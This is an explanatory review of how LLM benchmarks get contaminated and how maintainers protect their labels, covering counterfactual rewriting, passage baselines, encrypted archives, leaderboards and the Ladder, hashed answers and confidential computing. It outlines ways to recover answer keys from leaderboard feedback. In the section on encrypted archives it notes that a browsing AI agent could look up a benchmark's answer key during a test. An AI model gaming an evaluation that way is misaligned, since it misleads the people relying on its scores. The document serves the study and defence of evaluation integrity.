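Without the passage, GPT-4o correctly answered 41% of HotpotQA, 35% of 2WikiMQA and 27% of MuSiQue. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B answered 26% of HotpotQA. This is good evidence that many questions can be answered without reading the passage, but weaker evidence that the models trained on the benchmarks, because the questions concern facts that are also in Wikipedia and some have only two plausible answers.

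The other checks are harder to interpret. Claude 3 Haiku gave the old label to 40% of the contradictory HotpotQA questions, compared with 18% for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had answered more questions without the passage. A model with weaker reading comprehension may overlook the change in the question. Rewording the 2WikiMQA questions cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 83% to 50% but raised Phi-4's from 63% to 80%. Memory cannot explain the rise, so wording must affect scores in other ways too.

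Fang and colleagues ran the checks with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and rewrote between 61% of the items (MuSiQue) and 81% (2WikiMQA). These percentages are not leak rates, because the method also flags some items that are merely hard. In the published algorithm, one suspicious result is enough to flag an item, and a wrong answer to the reworded question counts as suspicious even if the model also got the original wrong.

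For each flagged item, the program must find the sentences that support the label. DeepSeek-R1 answers the reworded question and explains its reasoning step by step, quoting the document. The program combines the explanation, question and answer into one search query and uses embeddings to retrieve the most similar parts of the document. It then checks whether the model can answer from those parts alone, and searches again if it cannot. Including the explanation helps with questions that need several facts, because a necessary sentence may share few words with the question.

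A language model then proposes a false answer and edits the evidence to support it. In the paper's illustration, "Dubai" becomes "Mars". The result is a counterfactual passage, which contradicts known facts and gives the question a new label. The model writes several versions, and the program keeps the one with the largest value of

PPL(question) − PPL(question | passage)

PPL is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Suppose the question has a perplexity of 20 on its own, 8 after one version of the passage and 12 after another. The differences are 12 and 8, so the program keeps the first version. The formula measures how much the passage helps a model predict the wording of the question. That sounds more like relevance than contradiction, but Fang and colleagues interpret a large difference as a sign that the passage strongly contradicts what the model knows.

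### What happened to the scores

The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on the original and rewritten benchmarks.

| Model | 2WikiMQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | MultiFieldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 → 45 | 60 → 41 | 23 → 33 | 41 → 36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 → 58 | 65 → 43 | 34 → 36 | 35 → 37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83 → 57 | 64 → 43 | 28 → 33 | 40 → 33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83 → 53 | 64 → 41 | 35 → 35 | 42 → 31 |
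| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 → 59 | 54 → 48 | 29 → 32 | 27 → 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 → 56 | 46 → 31 | 11 → 12 | 39 → 37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67 → 55 | 68 → 45 | 42 → 37 | 49 → 38 |
| GPT-4o | 72 → 55 | 69 → 45 | 51 → 39 | 46 → 40 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 → 53 | 60 → 33 | 36 → 29 | 34 → 30 |
| Phi-4 | 63 → 60 | 57 → 38 | 23 → 21 | 34 → 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 → 53 | 72 → 42 | 57 → 41 | 36 → 33 |

Fang and colleagues call this measure exact match, but it must be looser than that. Phi-4's score on the original 2WikiMQA is 63% by this measure but only 23% by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Under the usual definitions, F1 is never lower than exact match. The program may count an answer as correct if it contains the label.

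Every model's score fell on HotpotQA, by an average of 21 points. The average fall was 11 points on 2WikiMQA, 5 on MultiFieldQA and 2 on MuSiQue. On MuSiQue, five models' scores rose, five fell and one stayed the same.

If memory explains the losses after the rewriting, the models that answered the most questions without the passage should lose the most. This holds fairly well on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did best without the passage and were among the models that lost most. It does not hold on 2WikiMQA, where GPT-4o and Phi-4 both scored 35% without the passage, but GPT-4o lost 17 points and Phi-4 lost only 3.

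The experiment also lacks a model known to be clean, so it is hard to tell whether scores fall because memorized answers no longer help or because the rewriting damaged the items. For example, a long document may mention Dubai again in a sentence that the program did not edit, which leaves evidence for two answers.

In another experiment, Fang and colleagues rewrote HotpotQA a second time, asking the language model for a random alternative answer and changing the evidence to match. Averaged over ten models, accuracy was 60% on the original, 45% with random answers and 41% with counterfactual ones. They conclude that counterfactual rewriting protects better against cheating. But a memorized label is wrong after either kind of rewriting, so memorization cannot easily explain the four-point difference between them. A more likely reason is that models tend not to follow passages that contradict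 what they learned in training.

Fang and colleagues also argue that the new passages are harder to memorise, because four models had a higher training loss on the rewritten 2WikiMQA than on the original. A higher loss might only mean that the models already knew the original. The rewritten benchmark also has one fixed passage per item, so once it is public, anyone who wants to cheat can train on it like any other benchmark. Other methods of updating benchmarks have had mixed results. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) tested 20 of them and found that no method was significantly more resistant to contamination than no update on every one of its five benchmarks.

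*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) similarly kept MuSiQue's questions but replaced each fact on the way to the answer with a fictional one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 59.1% with the original evidence to 50.9% with the new evidence, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 35.0% to 24.8%. As with LastingBench, these falls may reflect lost recall, harder passages or both. Without any passage, both models scored zero. The design almost guarantees this, since a model can hardly guess an invented name, but it is the result a maintainer wants from a defence against stored answers.

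### Passages also help honest developers

A passage also makes it easier for developers to keep test items out of their training data, because a long text identifies an item better than a short question does. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a tool for finding exact matches in 46 terabytes of text and used it to check 24 benchmarks. For most benchmarks they searched for the question, but for reading-comprehension tests they searched for the passage.

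The tool takes a run of 50 characters starting at each word of the text, and calculates

η = runs that occur in the training data / all runs

An item is "dirty" if η is at least 80%, "suspicious" if it is from 20% to 80%, and "clean" if it is below 20%. The ferry question has only 42 characters, too few for a single run. The notice has 92 characters and eight runs, and a 1,000-word document has nearly a thousand runs. Short questions can also match by accident. Xu and colleagues found the commonsense test question "Where do you buy vegetables?" in unrelated dialogue.

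Length also makes the search less sensitive to small edits. If a copy of the ferry notice changes the crossing time from 85 to 75 minutes, seven of the eight runs no longer match, so η falls to 12.5% and the tool classifies the item as clean. In a document of 1,000 words, the same edit would stop only about nine runs from matching, though a thorough paraphrase would still go undetected.

The passage supplied with a question should be new for this method to work well. Xu and colleagues classified 40.1% of the SQuAD items they sampled as dirty in DCLM-baseline, a large web corpus, but many of these matches may be the original Wikipedia articles. A developer who removes every match also loses useful encyclopaedia text. If the maintainer wrote the passage for the benchmark, a match is much stronger evidence that the item leaked, and removing it loses almost no useful text.

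### Can a cheat train on the whole family?

If a benchmark changes its passages, a cheat can train on many versions of them. For example, a short program could combine 60 departure times, 40 crossing times and 20 delays into 48,000 ferry notices and calculate the label for each. A model trained on them would probably learn to add the three numbers, which is easier than memorising all the answers.

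The score is then accurate for that one skill but overstates general reading ability, since the model may still fail when the boat makes a stop on the way. The risk is real, given how much semantic duplicates of some murder mysteries helped Olmo 3 with other mysteries from the same benchmark.

Changing the numbers in one template is therefore a weak defence. A better set of passages would also vary which facts matter, where they appear and how they combine. For example, one notice might give the delay as a percentage, and another might cancel the 9:40 sailing in fog. This takes more work, because someone has to check each new label.

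*SpecRead* (Huang and Liu, 2026), a benchmark of hardware manuals, illustrates a further weakness of altering well-known passages. Huang and Liu use scripts to plant contradictions in public specifications, for example by changing a number or deleting a condition, and ask the model to find them. They claim the benchmark resists contamination because they can make new items of this kind on demand.

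But a model that remembers the original manual could notice the altered sentence without understanding why it is wrong. To estimate how often this would work, Huang and Liu used a program to compare each altered text with the original. The program located 35.2% of the contradictions well enough to count as correct. It did not do better because the reference answer also includes the sentence that the altered one contradicts. A maintainer can keep models from relying on memory of the original by writing a new passage.

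### Does a counterfactual passage test reading?

A counterfactual benchmark rewards a model for answering as if a false statement were true. A model that understands the passage perfectly but answers from what it learned in training will get the item wrong.

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models follow such passages. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions that each model could already answer, each with a short false statement supporting a wrong answer. The models switched to that wrong answer in 75.4% of cases. In a counterfactual benchmark, that wrong answer would have been the correct label, so the models would have lost about a quarter of the marks on these questions.

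The rate also varied between models, from 64% for Qwen3-8B to 85% for Qwen3-32B, so two models that read equally well could score 20 points apart. These models were fairly small and did not use extended reasoning, and each passage was a single claim, so the figures may not hold for stronger models or long documents.

Wang and colleagues tried telling the models to rely on the applicable passage and not to correct it with outside knowledge, but this did not solve the problem. The share following the false statement fell to 69.4%, and accuracy with a true passage also fell, from 98.7% to 91.3%. The prompt also told models to abstain when applicable evidence was missing or conflicting, which may have made them too cautious. In a different set-up, eight models in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) followed a contradicting document in 95% to 99% of cases, so the size of the effect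 depends a good deal on the details of the test.

When Wang and colleagues gave models both a true and a false statement, the models chose the false answer in 38.1% of cases if the false statement came first and 3.9% if the true one did. If a rewritten document still contains one of the original sentences, that sentence's position could determine which answer the model gives.

Newer models show the same tension. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions they could answer from memory, paired with passages that gave a false answer. In most of the datasets, the models usually gave the passage's answer. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. The models followed the passage least often on FaithEval, a benchmark with openly counterfactual claims, and the GPT and Claude models answered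 from memory most often. A passage that moves Dubai to Mars may therefore penalise models for detecting an error that most users would want them to detect.

### Invented passages

The simplest way to avoid the conflict is to write about things that do not exist. No model has learned anything about the Amsel ferry, so the notice doesn't contradict its training. CRiT-QA only partly avoids the conflict, because its questions still name real people and things. For example, a question can give a real film a fictional distributor, which contradicts what the model learned about the film.

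For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) had writers invent nearly 18,000 documents about imaginary people, places and events, with five questions for each. About a fifth of the questions have no answer in the document, and the correct response is to say so. Without the documents, the models they tested did poorly on the answerable questions. On TriviaQA, whose questions concern real facts, removing the context made little difference.

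Invented passages protect a benchmark only until a model trains on them. In *FictionalQA* (2025), training on invented documents without the questions about them made models better at predicting the answers. Training on ordinary web text did not. A leaked passage can therefore teach a model the label even if the question never leaks.

Monteiro and colleagues expected this and split their benchmark into five parts, planning to release them one at a time between June 2024 and June 2025. They advised anyone testing on only one part to use the latest. This delayed the problem, but the schedule has ended, and a model trained in 2026 could have seen all five parts. Maintainers who rely on unseen passages therefore have to keep writing new ones.

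### What a passage cannot test

A benchmark can't measure some abilities, such as recall, if it supplies the answer with the question. If it asks when two countries signed a treaty and includes a page that gives the date, it tests reading instead. A test of medical knowledge would have the same problem if it came with the relevant textbook chapter.

A maintainer can sometimes supply the details of a case and leave the model to provide the knowledge. For example, a medical item could include a patient's history and blood results without explaining how to interpret them. Changing one result could then change the diagnosis, making a memorized answer wrong. The item would still test medical knowledge, but an expert would have to confirm each new label. This method does not work for isolated facts such as the date of a treaty, so tests of recall need some other protection.

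### Reporting accuracy with and without the passage

Any benchmark that supplies passages should report a score with the passage and a score without it (the no-context baseline). An example in Xia's *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) shows why the usual single score is not enough. Two systems both score 0.60 with the passage, but without it one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. The passage added 0.50 to the first system's score and only 0.10 to the second's.

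For long documents, Xia adds a third condition, in which the model receives only the sentences needed for the answer. The share of the possible benefit that a model gets from the full document is then

(score with full document − score without) / (score with needed sentences only − score without)

If both systems would score 0.90 with only the needed sentences, the shares are 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5% and 0.10 / 0.40 = 25%. The share is not useful if the needed sentences do not improve on the baseline, so maintainers should also publish the separate scores.

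SpecRead is an example of such a report. On a sample of 60 questions, the small model Ministral-3B answered 22 correctly (36.7%) with the specification and 3 (5.0%) without it. Huang and Liu traced those 3 answers to two questions that gave too much away and one lucky guess, and rewrote one of the questions. They draw conclusions only from the 20 questions about facts in the text. The other 40 ask the model to find a fault in a document, which is impossible without the document, so a score of zero on them is not evidence for or against contamination.

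The instructions for the baseline also affect the result. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a benchmark of questions about document collections, told models to guess when unsure. It estimated that a model would get about 3% of all the questions right by chance, and found that models did better than chance on yes/no questions. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory over long contexts, told models to abstain unless they were confident. It removed 190 of 1,604 questions because at least two of three models answered each of them correctly without the context. Asking for guesses shows more fully how much a cheat could gain without reading, while allowing abstention gives cleaner evidence of what a model believes it knows. A maintainer should say which instruction the test used.

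A low baseline does not rule out cheating, because a model may output a memorised answer only when the prompt includes a passage from its training data. Detecting this requires testing the model with new passages. The results below are invented and cover a set of items like the ferry question.

| Model | No passage | Published passages | New passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, and has never seen the items | 0% | 60% | 60% |
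| Always recites the stored answer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Recites only when it recognises the passage | 0% | 100% | 60% |

The new passages have to be about as difficult as the published ones, or an uncontaminated model will show a gap too. A maintainer can check this by testing a model whose training ended before the benchmark existed. If that model also does worse on the new passages, at least part of the gap comes from their difficulty.

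## Can a benchmark be published without exposing its labels?

Writing new passages is continual work, so many maintainers publish one fixed set of items and look for another way to protect the labels. Some methods hide the labels only from crawlers, while others hide them from the people who build models or even the people who run the test. Outsiders can usually check less when a method hides the labels from more readers.

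### A locked file with the key beside it

The easiest method, and the main recommendation of Jacovi and colleagues, is to encrypt the test file and publish the key next to it. Their example is a password-protected zip archive. Anyone who wants to run the benchmark copies the password from the download page and gets the complete file.

A crawler downloads what it finds and passes on whatever text it can read. Ordinary crawling software doesn't look for a password on the page and try it, so the ferry question and its label stay unreadable in the encrypted archive. The password can be short and public because it only has to add a step that a person performs and a crawler does not.

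Compressing a label file without a password may not keep the labels out of training data. Anyone can open the file, and Jacovi and colleagues warn that some crawling systems automatically decompress files and undo simple obfuscation.

They call their method public-key encryption, but that term normally refers to a system with two keys. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the owner of the private key can open it, so the public couldn't use a benchmark locked this way. Their method uses a zip archive with a single password that both locks and opens it. A maintainer needs only a common archiving program.

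The method fails if even one reader unpacks the archive and uploads the contents. Jacovi and colleagues therefore add a licence with a "no derivatives" clause, such as Creative Commons' CC BY-ND 4.0. This lets people share the work but not altered versions, which Jacovi and colleagues take to include unencrypted copies.

The licence probably does not achieve this by itself. It lets users make the technical changes they need to use the work, including changes that get around technical protection, and such changes alone do not count as an adaptation. A maintainer should therefore also ask users explicitly not to post plain-text copies. The clause also has a drawback, because nobody else may publish a translation or an updated version of the benchmark without permission.

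A benchmark's terms of use can forbid developers to train on its test data. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) quotes the rules of a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which impose this condition on developers who publish results and require them to retract those results if it turns out that they broke it. The possible penalties include a public correction and a permanent ban. Such rules apply to people whom a published password doesn't stop, but a maintainer can enforce them only after discovering a violation.

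The website that hosts the file can also undo the encryption. Many dataset sites display a file's contents in the browser, where a crawler can read them. Jacovi and colleagues ask these sites to leave test data out of their viewers and to show a few examples that have already leaked. A site can also require users to request access, which keeps crawlers out but doesn't prevent a user from reposting the file on a site with weaker protections.

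The argument for these protections is based on how crawlers work, not on an experiment, and it is weaker now than it was in 2023. An AI agent that browses the web can read a download page and enter a password, so a model that looks for an answer key during a test could get it.

### How many benchmarks take this precaution?

Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices. One of these is to include a canary string or encrypt the test files with a public key. A benchmark got 15 points if its developers did this in all relevant files, 10 if they did it in some, 5 if they only mentioned the risk of contamination, and none if they ignored it.

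Only "a few" of the 24 benchmarks had adopted the practice. Reuel and colleagues name GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and BIG-bench as pioneers. They contrast GPQA's overall quality with that of MMLU, which developers report just as readily but which got the lowest overall score.

The criterion accepts either encryption or a canary string, so the number of benchmarks that encrypt their files must be smaller than the number that meet it. Encryption works even on a crawler whose owner has never heard of the benchmark, whereas a canary string works only if the developer searches for it. BIG-bench has a canary string, but parts of it still reached GPT-4's training data. Eight of the 24 benchmarks do not test language models or similar systems. One of them consists of Atari games and has no list of answers for a crawler to collect, so the low uptake matters less there.

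### Leaderboards that keep the labels

A maintainer can also publish the questions and keep the labels on a server. Entrants run their models on their own computers and upload the models' answers. The server compares them with the labels and publishes a score on a leaderboard.

Withholding the labels stops developers from copying them, which a published password cannot do. But the questions remain public, so developers can still write their own labels. Jacovi and colleagues add that leaderboards usually protect only the final test set. Developers also need a labeled practice set to check their progress, and that set remains exposed.

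Running the server is expensive, and many leaderboards eventually close. If people have to judge the answers, the host may have to pay for each entrant's evaluation. Researchers also avoid the effort of submitting. Jacovi and colleagues picked five datasets at random from the Allen Institute for AI's leaderboards. On average, researchers had cited each dataset and reported practice-set results for 4.2 models without submitting them to its leaderboard.

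### Learning the labels from the score

Each score a server returns reveals a little about the labels. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions and the server reports exact scores. An entrant who changes one answer and resubmits learns the label of that question, because the score rises if the new answer is right and falls if it is wrong. By repeating this for each question, the entrant can recover the entire answer key in about 1,000 submissions.

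A less obvious attack needs fewer submissions. The entrant uploads 100 sheets of random answers, which by luck score slightly above or below 50%. The entrant reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 100 sheets on each question. The combined sheet will score about 60%, or about 69% with 400 sheets, although nobody has read the questions. On new questions, the same procedure gets 50%.

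Honest entrants can do the same thing slowly and without meaning to. They try a change, keep it if the score rises, and end up adapting their system to the quirks of one test set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, dealt with this by calculating the public scores from one part of the test set and the final ranking from another. Kaggle also limited how often entrants could submit and how precise the scores were. These measures improved the final ranking, but entrants could still inflate the public one.

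Blum and Hardt proposed a different rule, the Ladder, for deciding which scores to publish:

1. The server scores the new submission without showing the result.
2. If it beats the entrant's best published score by more than a set margin, the server publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise, the server shows the old score again.

With a margin of 0.01 and a best score of 0.70, a submission that scores 0.706 gets the reply 0.70, and one that scores 0.713 gets 0.71. Changing one answer in 1,000 moves the score by only 0.001, so the reply doesn't reveal whether the new answer is correct. The random answer sheets also become nearly useless, because the server returns the same number for most of them and the entrant can't tell which scored above 50%.

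The rule works because a score can rise by a full margin only a limited number of times. With a margin of 0.01, that is about 100 times, however many submissions the entrant makes. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the published best score is at most of the order

(log *k* / *n*)^(1/3)

for a test of *n* items after *k* submissions. Under Kaggle's rules, the error could grow with √*k*. They also prove that no method can get the error below the order of (log *k* / *n*)^(1/2).

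The Ladder's guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. By the formula in Blum and Hardt's theorem, a maintainer who wants the published score to be within 10 points of the truth after 100 submissions needs more than 30,000 items, and most AI benchmarks have far fewer. But the formula covers the worst case, and the method did much better in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, where its scores showed only a small bias while Kaggle's quickly became inaccurate.

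They also replayed the submissions from a real Kaggle competition about photo quality. The differences between the Ladder's ranking and Kaggle's were small and not statistically significant. Entrants had hardly overfitted in that competition, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest leaderboard, but it doesn't show that such a leaderboard needs the Ladder.

An entrant can get more feedback by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts require about ten times as many. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that applies the rule to each place in the ranking instead of to each entrant, so it doesn't require knowing who owns which account.

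Developers of language models can exploit feedback just by choosing which results to publish. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on the answers of anonymous models, and released only the strongest result. If 27 equally good models with a true accuracy of 60% took a test of 1,000 items, the best would score about 63% by luck. The gain would be smaller for real versions of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes, but readers cannot tell how large it is when the leaderboard leaves out the weaker results.

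### Publishing a hash of each answer

A leaderboard needs a trusted server that somebody pays for. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to do without that server. The proposal is meant for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, where an answer key would itself be a manual, but it would protect other labels in the same way.

It relies on a hash function. The same text always gives the same short code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. Websites store passwords like this, so they can check a password without keeping a copy of it. A benchmark of this kind, called a hashmark, takes shape as follows:

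1. Experts write questions and answers, and hash each answer together with its question.
2. An auditor sends the questions, without the hashes, to the other experts, who answer those they can and return hashes of their own answers.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or on which the hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text, each with the hash of its answer.

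A developer hashes each question together with the model's answer and counts how many results match the published hashes. Even the auditor never sees the labels. A crawler can collect the whole file without harm, because memorising a hash does not give a model the answer. Each hash includes the question, so an attacker cannot use one table of hashed answers for every question.

Anyone can still hash guesses and look for a match, so Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash function. The table shows how long one processor core needs to try every possible answer at 0.1 seconds per guess and at Bricman's example setting of about a minute per guess.

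| Kind of answer | Possible answers | 0.1 seconds per guess | One minute per guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 4 | 0.4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| A time of day, such as 11:25 | 1,440 | 2.4 minutes | 1 day |
| One of a million names | 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 1.9 years |
| One of a billion phrases | 1,000,000,000 | 3.2 years | 1,900 years |

So a hash doesn't protect multiple-choice tests at all, and it barely protects the ferry item. An attacker with more hardware can shorten even the longer times. A thousand cores, each taking 0.1 seconds per guess, would try a billion phrases in 28 hours, although the recommended functions also use a lot of memory, which makes such an attack more expensive.

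The slow hash also burdens honest users. Checking 1,000 answers at a minute each takes one core almost 17 hours.

An attacker can save time by having a language model list the most likely answers. If the right one is among the first hundred, the slow setting delays the attacker by less than two hours. Bricman acknowledges this and replies that a model that finds the answer within a hundred attempts already has part of the knowledge. That reply is fair when the concern is dangerous knowledge, but it is less reassuring for a benchmark, because the attacker ends up with a confirmed label to train on.

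A developer could also use the hashes to grade a model's answers during training, letting the model attempt each question many times and rewarding the attempts whose hash matches. The developer would not need to guess answers systematically. Bricman argues that a match offers little guidance for training because it gives no partial credit, but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often uses this kind of right-or-wrong signal. A leaderboard that reports one overall score is much harder to use this way.

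Comparing hashes also requires every question to have a single correct answer in a single standard form, such as the official name of a chemical, because even "11:25" and "11.25" have unrelated hashes. If the experts agreed on a wrong answer, someone who knows the right one sees only a mismatch and cannot tell who made the mistake. When *Hashmarks* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, trial versions were still only planned.

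### Running the test where nobody can look

All the methods described so far publish the questions in some form. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) keep both the questions and the labels private and bring the model to them. Their system supports five arrangements, which differ in who has to be trusted.

In three of these arrangements, one party has enough access to cheat. If the developer runs the model and the maintainer sends it questions, the developer sees the questions. If the maintainer runs an open model, the developer sees none of the benchmark and has to trust the score the maintainer reports. If a third party runs the test, it holds both the model and the benchmark.

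The fourth arrangement uses confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps a program's data secret even from the owner of the machine. The developer encrypts the model and the maintainer encrypts the benchmark, both with a public key that belongs to the protected environment, so only that environment can decrypt them. It then runs the test and releases the score. Both sides still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and the program that runs on the hardware. The program must not send the model's answers back to the developer, because the answers may repeat the questions.

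The fifth arrangement relies on cryptography instead of trust in hardware. The two sides' computers exchange scrambled messages to calculate the score together, and neither side learns the other's data. The model's weights stay secret, but its structure has to be public. The fastest systems also assume that both sides follow the agreed procedure.

Rajore and colleagues timed the arrangements on Llama 2 7B, using ten samples of 100 tokens each:

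| Arrangement | Time per sample | Time for a test of 5,153 items | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.0530 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 gigabytes |
| Confidential computing | 0.0535 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 gigabytes |
| Cryptography | 12.27 seconds | 17.6 hours | 199,000 gigabytes |

Confidential computing slowed the model by about 1%. The cryptographic version took over 200 times as long. Rajore and colleagues call this tractable, which is true for a small model and short answers, but current models are much larger and may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Confidential computing looks practical for them, although a test on one processor isn't enough to infer how much it would slow them on a large cluster.

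Outsiders cannot read a private benchmark, so they need another way to judge its quality. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor inspect 100 randomly chosen items. If 5% or more of the benchmark is faulty, the chance that all 100 look fine is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. To have a 99% chance of finding a fault when only 1% of the items are faulty, the auditor has to read about 460 items, which is most of the test for many benchmarks.

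A dishonest maintainer could show the auditor good items and then use different ones in the test. To prevent this, the maintainer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to each item, which keeps the item hidden but prevents anyone from changing it later. The auditor chooses which items to inspect, and the protected environment later checks that the test uses the set the maintainer committed to.

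A small audit of this kind can be informative. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. A random sample of 20 tasks would miss a problem that size less than once in 1,000 tries, provided the auditor can recognise a broken task. In software repair, recognising one can take an expert hours.

### Questions that a model can use but not read

Most recently, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* proposed hiding the questions and publishing the labels in plain text, the reverse of what a leaderboard does.

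One method relies on a difference between training a model and running one. When a standard Transformer language model processes a question, each layer calculates two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The model stores them in a cache so that it doesn't have to process the question again for each new word of the answer. To begin its answer, it needs only this cache and the list of numbers that represents the question's last token just before the final layer.

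Pretraining requires text because it teaches a model to predict each token from the ones before it. A benchmark's maintainer can therefore run each question through a model, discard the text, and publish the cache, the last token's state and the label. Other people can load the cache and state and have the model answer, but a crawler would find no question text to use for pretraining.

Publishing labels can carry little risk if the questions are withheld. In the translation experiments by Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, reference translations without their source sentences had little effect on scores. The proposal also includes programming tests such as HumanEval among the suitable benchmarks. That seems unwise, because a reference program reveals most of the question.

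Someone might also recover the questions from the cache. According to the proposal, known attacks do this well for an older type of attention (the part of the model that uses the keys and values) but much less well for the type many current models use. To make recovery harder, the proposal suggests adding noise to the published numbers or keeping the encoding model's weights secret.

Anyone who can run the model from the cache can also try a simpler attack, which is to tell the model to repeat the question. This may work regardless of the type, because a model that retains enough of the question to answer it may well retain enough to write it out, unless compression has removed the details.

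Someone could also deliberately train a model on the published labels. A program that can calculate the model's answer from the cache can also calculate how to change the weights to make the published label more likely, so fine-tuning doesn't need the complete text, contrary to the proposal's claim. Standard training software doesn't do this, and the proposal's claim of resistance covers only standard methods. The proposal is therefore best understood as a stronger form of the password-protected archive, which stops accidental leaks and slows down a determined cheat.

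Each model has its own internal numbers, so one model can't use a cache made by another. The proposal would encode each benchmark with a few widely used "anchor" models and translate the resulting caches for other models. Its evidence comes from experiments in which other researchers joined parts of different networks with little loss of performance. If the translation worked better for some models than for others, it would distort comparisons between their scores.

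The files are also large. For Llama 2 7B, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes. The proposal cites work in which a model kept its performance with 12% of the cache and lost only a little with 0.7%. Its estimate of 350 megabytes for 100,000 tokens matches the 0.7% figure, as does the estimate of about 3.7 gigabytes for MMLU on the conference poster for *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*. At 12%, MMLU would take up over 60 gigabytes, compared with a few megabytes as plain text.

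The method is best suited to tests where each item is a single question and answer. It doesn't suit long conversations or tests of AI agents, where each step depends on what the model did before. The paper is a position paper that relies on other groups' experiments, so the complete method still needs to be tried on a real benchmark.

### What each method hides, and from whom

| Method | What it hides | From whom | What outsiders can check | State of development |
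|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive with a published password | Questions and labels | Crawlers | Everything | In use |
| Hidden-label leaderboard | Labels | Everyone except the host | The questions | In use |
| Hashmark | Labels that are hard to guess | Everyone except the expert who wrote them | The questions, and whether a given answer matches | Proposed |
| Confidential computing | Questions, labels and model weights | Everyone except their owners | A random sample, if the maintainer agrees | Built, and timed on small models |
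| Published cache | Questions | Crawlers, and people who cannot recover the text | The labels | Proposed |

### Is secrecy worth the loss of scrutiny?

To settle the choice between open and secret benchmarks, Truong and colleagues would keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design. The content consists of the questions, the labels and the rules that turn answers into a score. The design explains what the test is supposed to measure and gives evidence that it does so.

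One proposed model is the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Its publisher guards the questions but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. Another is the face-recognition testing done by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute keeps its test images secret, often even after a test has ended, but publishes its methods and detailed reports on errors, including differences between demographic groups.

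Truong and colleagues base part of their argument on economics. If developers know exactly how a test turns results into a score, they can concentrate on whatever counts most. In one economic model they cite, people spread their effort over several goals when the examiner keeps the weighting uncertain. They accept that such results depend on the assumptions, and that openness can be better when developers respond by improving their AI models. They offer theory and case studies as evidence, which doesn't settle how much more accurate private tests are.

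People who favour full openness reply that hidden material can conceal bias and gives an advantage to those with inside access. They would deal with contamination by continually adding new items. HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University, comes close to full openness. It publishes its questions, the models' answers and its scoring programs, so anyone can check the results but also train on the questions.

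Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. Aleithan and colleagues found solutions in SWE-bench's bug reports by reading the tasks, and Alam checked labels against the documents that supported them. If a test is secret, a wrong label can keep lowering the scores of models that answer correctly, and their developers have no way to challenge it. A random audit reduces this risk, but only if the auditor is independent and knows the subject.

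Results on public benchmarks are often hard to reproduce too, which weakens reproducibility as an argument for openness. Of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues examined, 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results, and another 4 had one for only some of the results. Still, an outsider can write the missing script for a public test, which isn't possible for a private one. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* adds that private testing can limit how often people test their models and, if it costs money, can put developers of open models at a disadvantage.

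Conflicts of interest are harder to resolve. Scale AI runs private leaderboards called SEAL and sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues point out that the data a client buys could resemble the test tasks, which would raise that client's score even if no test items leaked. Publishing the test's design wouldn't reveal this, because two sets of problems can fit the same description but differ in how closely they resemble the client's training data. Someone with no stake in the ranking would have to compare the test with the training data, and both are trade secrets.

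## How are labels kept safe while models are being tested?

Running a private test on a leading model usually reveals the questions to the model's developer, because most of these models run on their developers' computers. Outsiders reach them through a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. To test such a model on the ferry item, a maintainer has to send its developer the notice and the question. The maintainer doesn't have to send the label, 11:25, if a program on their own computer compares it with the model's answer.

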